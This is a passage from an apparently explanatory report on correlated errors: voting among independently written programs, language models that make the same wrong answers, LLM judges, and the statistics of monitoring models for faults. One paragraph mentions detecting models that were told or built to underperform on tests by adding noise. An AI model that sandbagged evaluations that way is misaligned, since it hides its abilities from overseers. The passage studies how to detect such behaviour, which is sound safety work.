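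Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Programs from the two universities also failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of those too.

Some parts of the problem misled several programmers in the same way. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Knight and Leveson note that two earlier experiments had treated matching outputs as correct, so they could have missed errors that the programs shared. Supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accuse some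 of these critics of misdescribing it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI systems from several companies wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs by different AI systems, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

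Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and the other two in a group could usually outvote it. The remaining 47 programs averaged only 173 failures, so voting was a much smaller improvement over a typical program.

Experiments cannot establish that failures are independent when those failures must be extremely rare, as in aircraft control software. Butler and Finelli argue this in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

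### Language models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average in the first collection, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Matching mistakes were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies.

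Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this trend, since good models that all answer a question correctly will seem to make the same mistake if the key is wrong.

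Models' errors overlap similarly on newer and more specialised tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then k judges carry about as much information as

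k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. With independent errors, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

Error rates for pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half of the time, and any two of them are both wrong a quarter of the time, as independent errors would imply. All three might still never be wrong together, or they might be wrong together a quarter of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the rate directly for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate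 suggested by the correlations between pairs. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Some apparent shared errors are differences in convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a case in which four models all gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram.

Other figures exaggerate the overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about the questions choose probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance is 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.04 for the forecasts, so the correlation between the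 errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the three models reason alike.

Choosing a reference model from a different company helps less than one might expect. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, Gorbett and colleagues show that

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

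If each model accepts 20% of false claims (p₁ = p₂ = 20%) and the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. In the experiments, which read the models' judgements from internal signals, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the signals, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

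These measurements concern models that different companies trained separately. The errors of perturbed variants of one model probably overlap at least as much.

### Nothing legitimate may have changed

Even with a sound reference and no shared error, a divergence can reflect a real change in the thing the model is predicting. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) describes the same ambiguity in automated laboratories, where a signal may change because of the specimen, the apparatus or the measurement.

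An organisation that keeps its old model can at least separate changes in the inputs from changes in the model. Suppose the average risk score at a lender rises from 20 last year to 27 this year, and the lender has also updated its model. It runs the old model on this year's applicants and gets an average of 25. Then

27 − 20 = (27 − 25) + (25 − 20) = 2 + 5

The new model accounts for two points and the new applicants for five, though running the new model on last year's applicants could give a somewhat different split. Neither part is necessarily a fault, because this year's applicants may be riskier and the new model may have corrected an underestimate.

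### The perturbation must be the right size

The divergence between a model and a perturbed variant can reveal something about the model only if the perturbation is neither zero nor so strong that the variant answers at random. With no perturbation, the variant gives the same answers as the model, so the divergence is zero whatever faults the model has. If the variant answers at random on questions with ten options, its answer differs from the model's 90% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong.

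Changing only the order of the training examples between fine-tuned copies was too weak a perturbation, and so was switching off some of Llama-2-7B's attention heads. Perturbations can also be too strong. The models that Tice and colleagues tested became incoherent when the noise rose above a certain strength.

The useful range of noise strengths also depends on the fault. Noise raised the scores of models told to underperform much more than those of the two models that the British AI Security Institute had built to underperform. Developers can choose a strength by testing on cases with known answers, as Liu and colleagues did when they added noise to detect wrong answers, but that strength may not suit another fault.

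### The normal range of differences must be known

A threshold based on a short record is unreliable. Suppose a hospital has recorded a model's alert rate for eight normal weeks and raises an alarm if the next week's rate is higher than all of them. If nothing has changed and there is no trend, each of the nine weeks is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 1/9, or 11%. The hospital needs 19 normal weeks to reduce this to 5%, and 99 to reduce it to 1%. Limits based on standard deviations need less data, but they require an assumption about how the rates normally vary.

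Even when the false-alarm rate is known, most alarms can be false if faults are rare. Suppose a model has a fault on 1% of days, and a daily check detects 90% of these faults but also raises a false alarm on 5% of normal days. Over 10,000 days, the check would detect 90 of the 100 faults and raise 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 days. So only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, would come on days with a fault. On days without an alarm, the chance of a fault would be about 0.1%.

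The false-alarm rate matters most in this example. Detecting every fault would raise the share of correct alarms to only 17%, but reducing false alarms to 0.5% of normal days would raise it to 65%. The share falls further when faults are rarer. In the live study by Chauvin and colleagues, a hosted model changed on about 0.24% of days. A check that detected 90% of those changes and raised false alarms on 5% of normal days would have been right in only about 4% of its alarms.

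Repeating the check after an alarm can help a great deal if false alarms happen by chance, but much less if they have a lasting cause, such as a new mix of patients. The table shows the probability of a fault after one, two or three alarms in a row, assuming any fault persists while the checks are repeated.

| Alarms in a row | All false alarms are independent | Half of false alarms have a lasting cause |
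|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 77% | 24% |
| 3 | 98% | 23% |

In the right-hand column, a harmless lasting cause sets off the alarm every time, and the other false alarms recur with the usual 5% probability. The third alarm slightly lowers the probability of a fault, because a real fault sets it off only 90% of the time. After two alarms, looking for the cause would be better than running the same check again. Similarly, by Kohli's formula, ten repeated checks whose results have a correlation of 0.4 when nothing is wrong are worth only about two independent ones.

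Requiring two alarms also means missing more faults, since the check will detect only 81% of them twice in a row.

### What supplies the missing information

A small random sample of cases with known outcomes can distinguish the two worlds, which no comparison of predictions can do. If the lender learns the outcomes for ten random applicants, it will find no mistakes in the first world and will have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one in the second. The precision of such a sample depends mainly on its size. With 100 random cases and a true error rate of 20%, the estimate has a standard deviation of four percentage points, whether the model has made a thousand predictions or a million. But the sample must be random, so the lender would have to lend to some applicants it would normally reject.

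The sample must also include cases on which the predictions agree. If people review only the disagreements, they will never find a shared error. In Kohli's experiment, 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, so a random sample of 50 of them would have had a 99% chance of including at least one wrong verdict.

Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. The classifier might help reviewers choose which cases to examine first, but it could not replace a random sample.

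A language model's judgements can supplement a small labelled sample, but the benefit is limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model under test, no correction for the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

Labels have errors too, and these can look like errors shared by all the models. If a reviewer rates an answer two points too low, every model that rated it correctly will seem to have overrated it by two points. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the labels add their full variance to the apparent shared error, but do not change how much the models disagree with each other. They correct for this by obtaining two independent labels for each answer, calculating the models' errors from each, and using the covariance between the two sets of errors. Random errors in the labels then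 cancel on average, but a mistake made by both reviewers remains.

Fixed reference cases with known answers take less work, because an organisation can reuse them after every update. But a small set can miss many faults. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the worst program failed on 0.97% of inputs, so it had a 14% chance of passing its 200 acceptance tests. A program that failed on 0.1% would have had an 82% chance. If a model makes no mistakes on 200 random cases, its error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Fixed cases also go out of date, because an unchanged model will keep passing them after the relation between inputs and outcomes has drifted. If the cases are public, a model may have learned the answers in training.

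Deliberately planting faults shows what share of them the check detects. The base-rate calculation needs this detection rate, and a record of normal days cannot provide it. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) describes a test in which researchers inserted errors into good answers and asked a language model to compare the two versions. With one set of instructions, the model missed 10% of the errors in coherence, 69% of those in comprehensiveness and 88% of those in consistency. Because detection can vary this much between types of error, a detection rate applies only to faults like the ones planted, and an average over all types would hide the differences.
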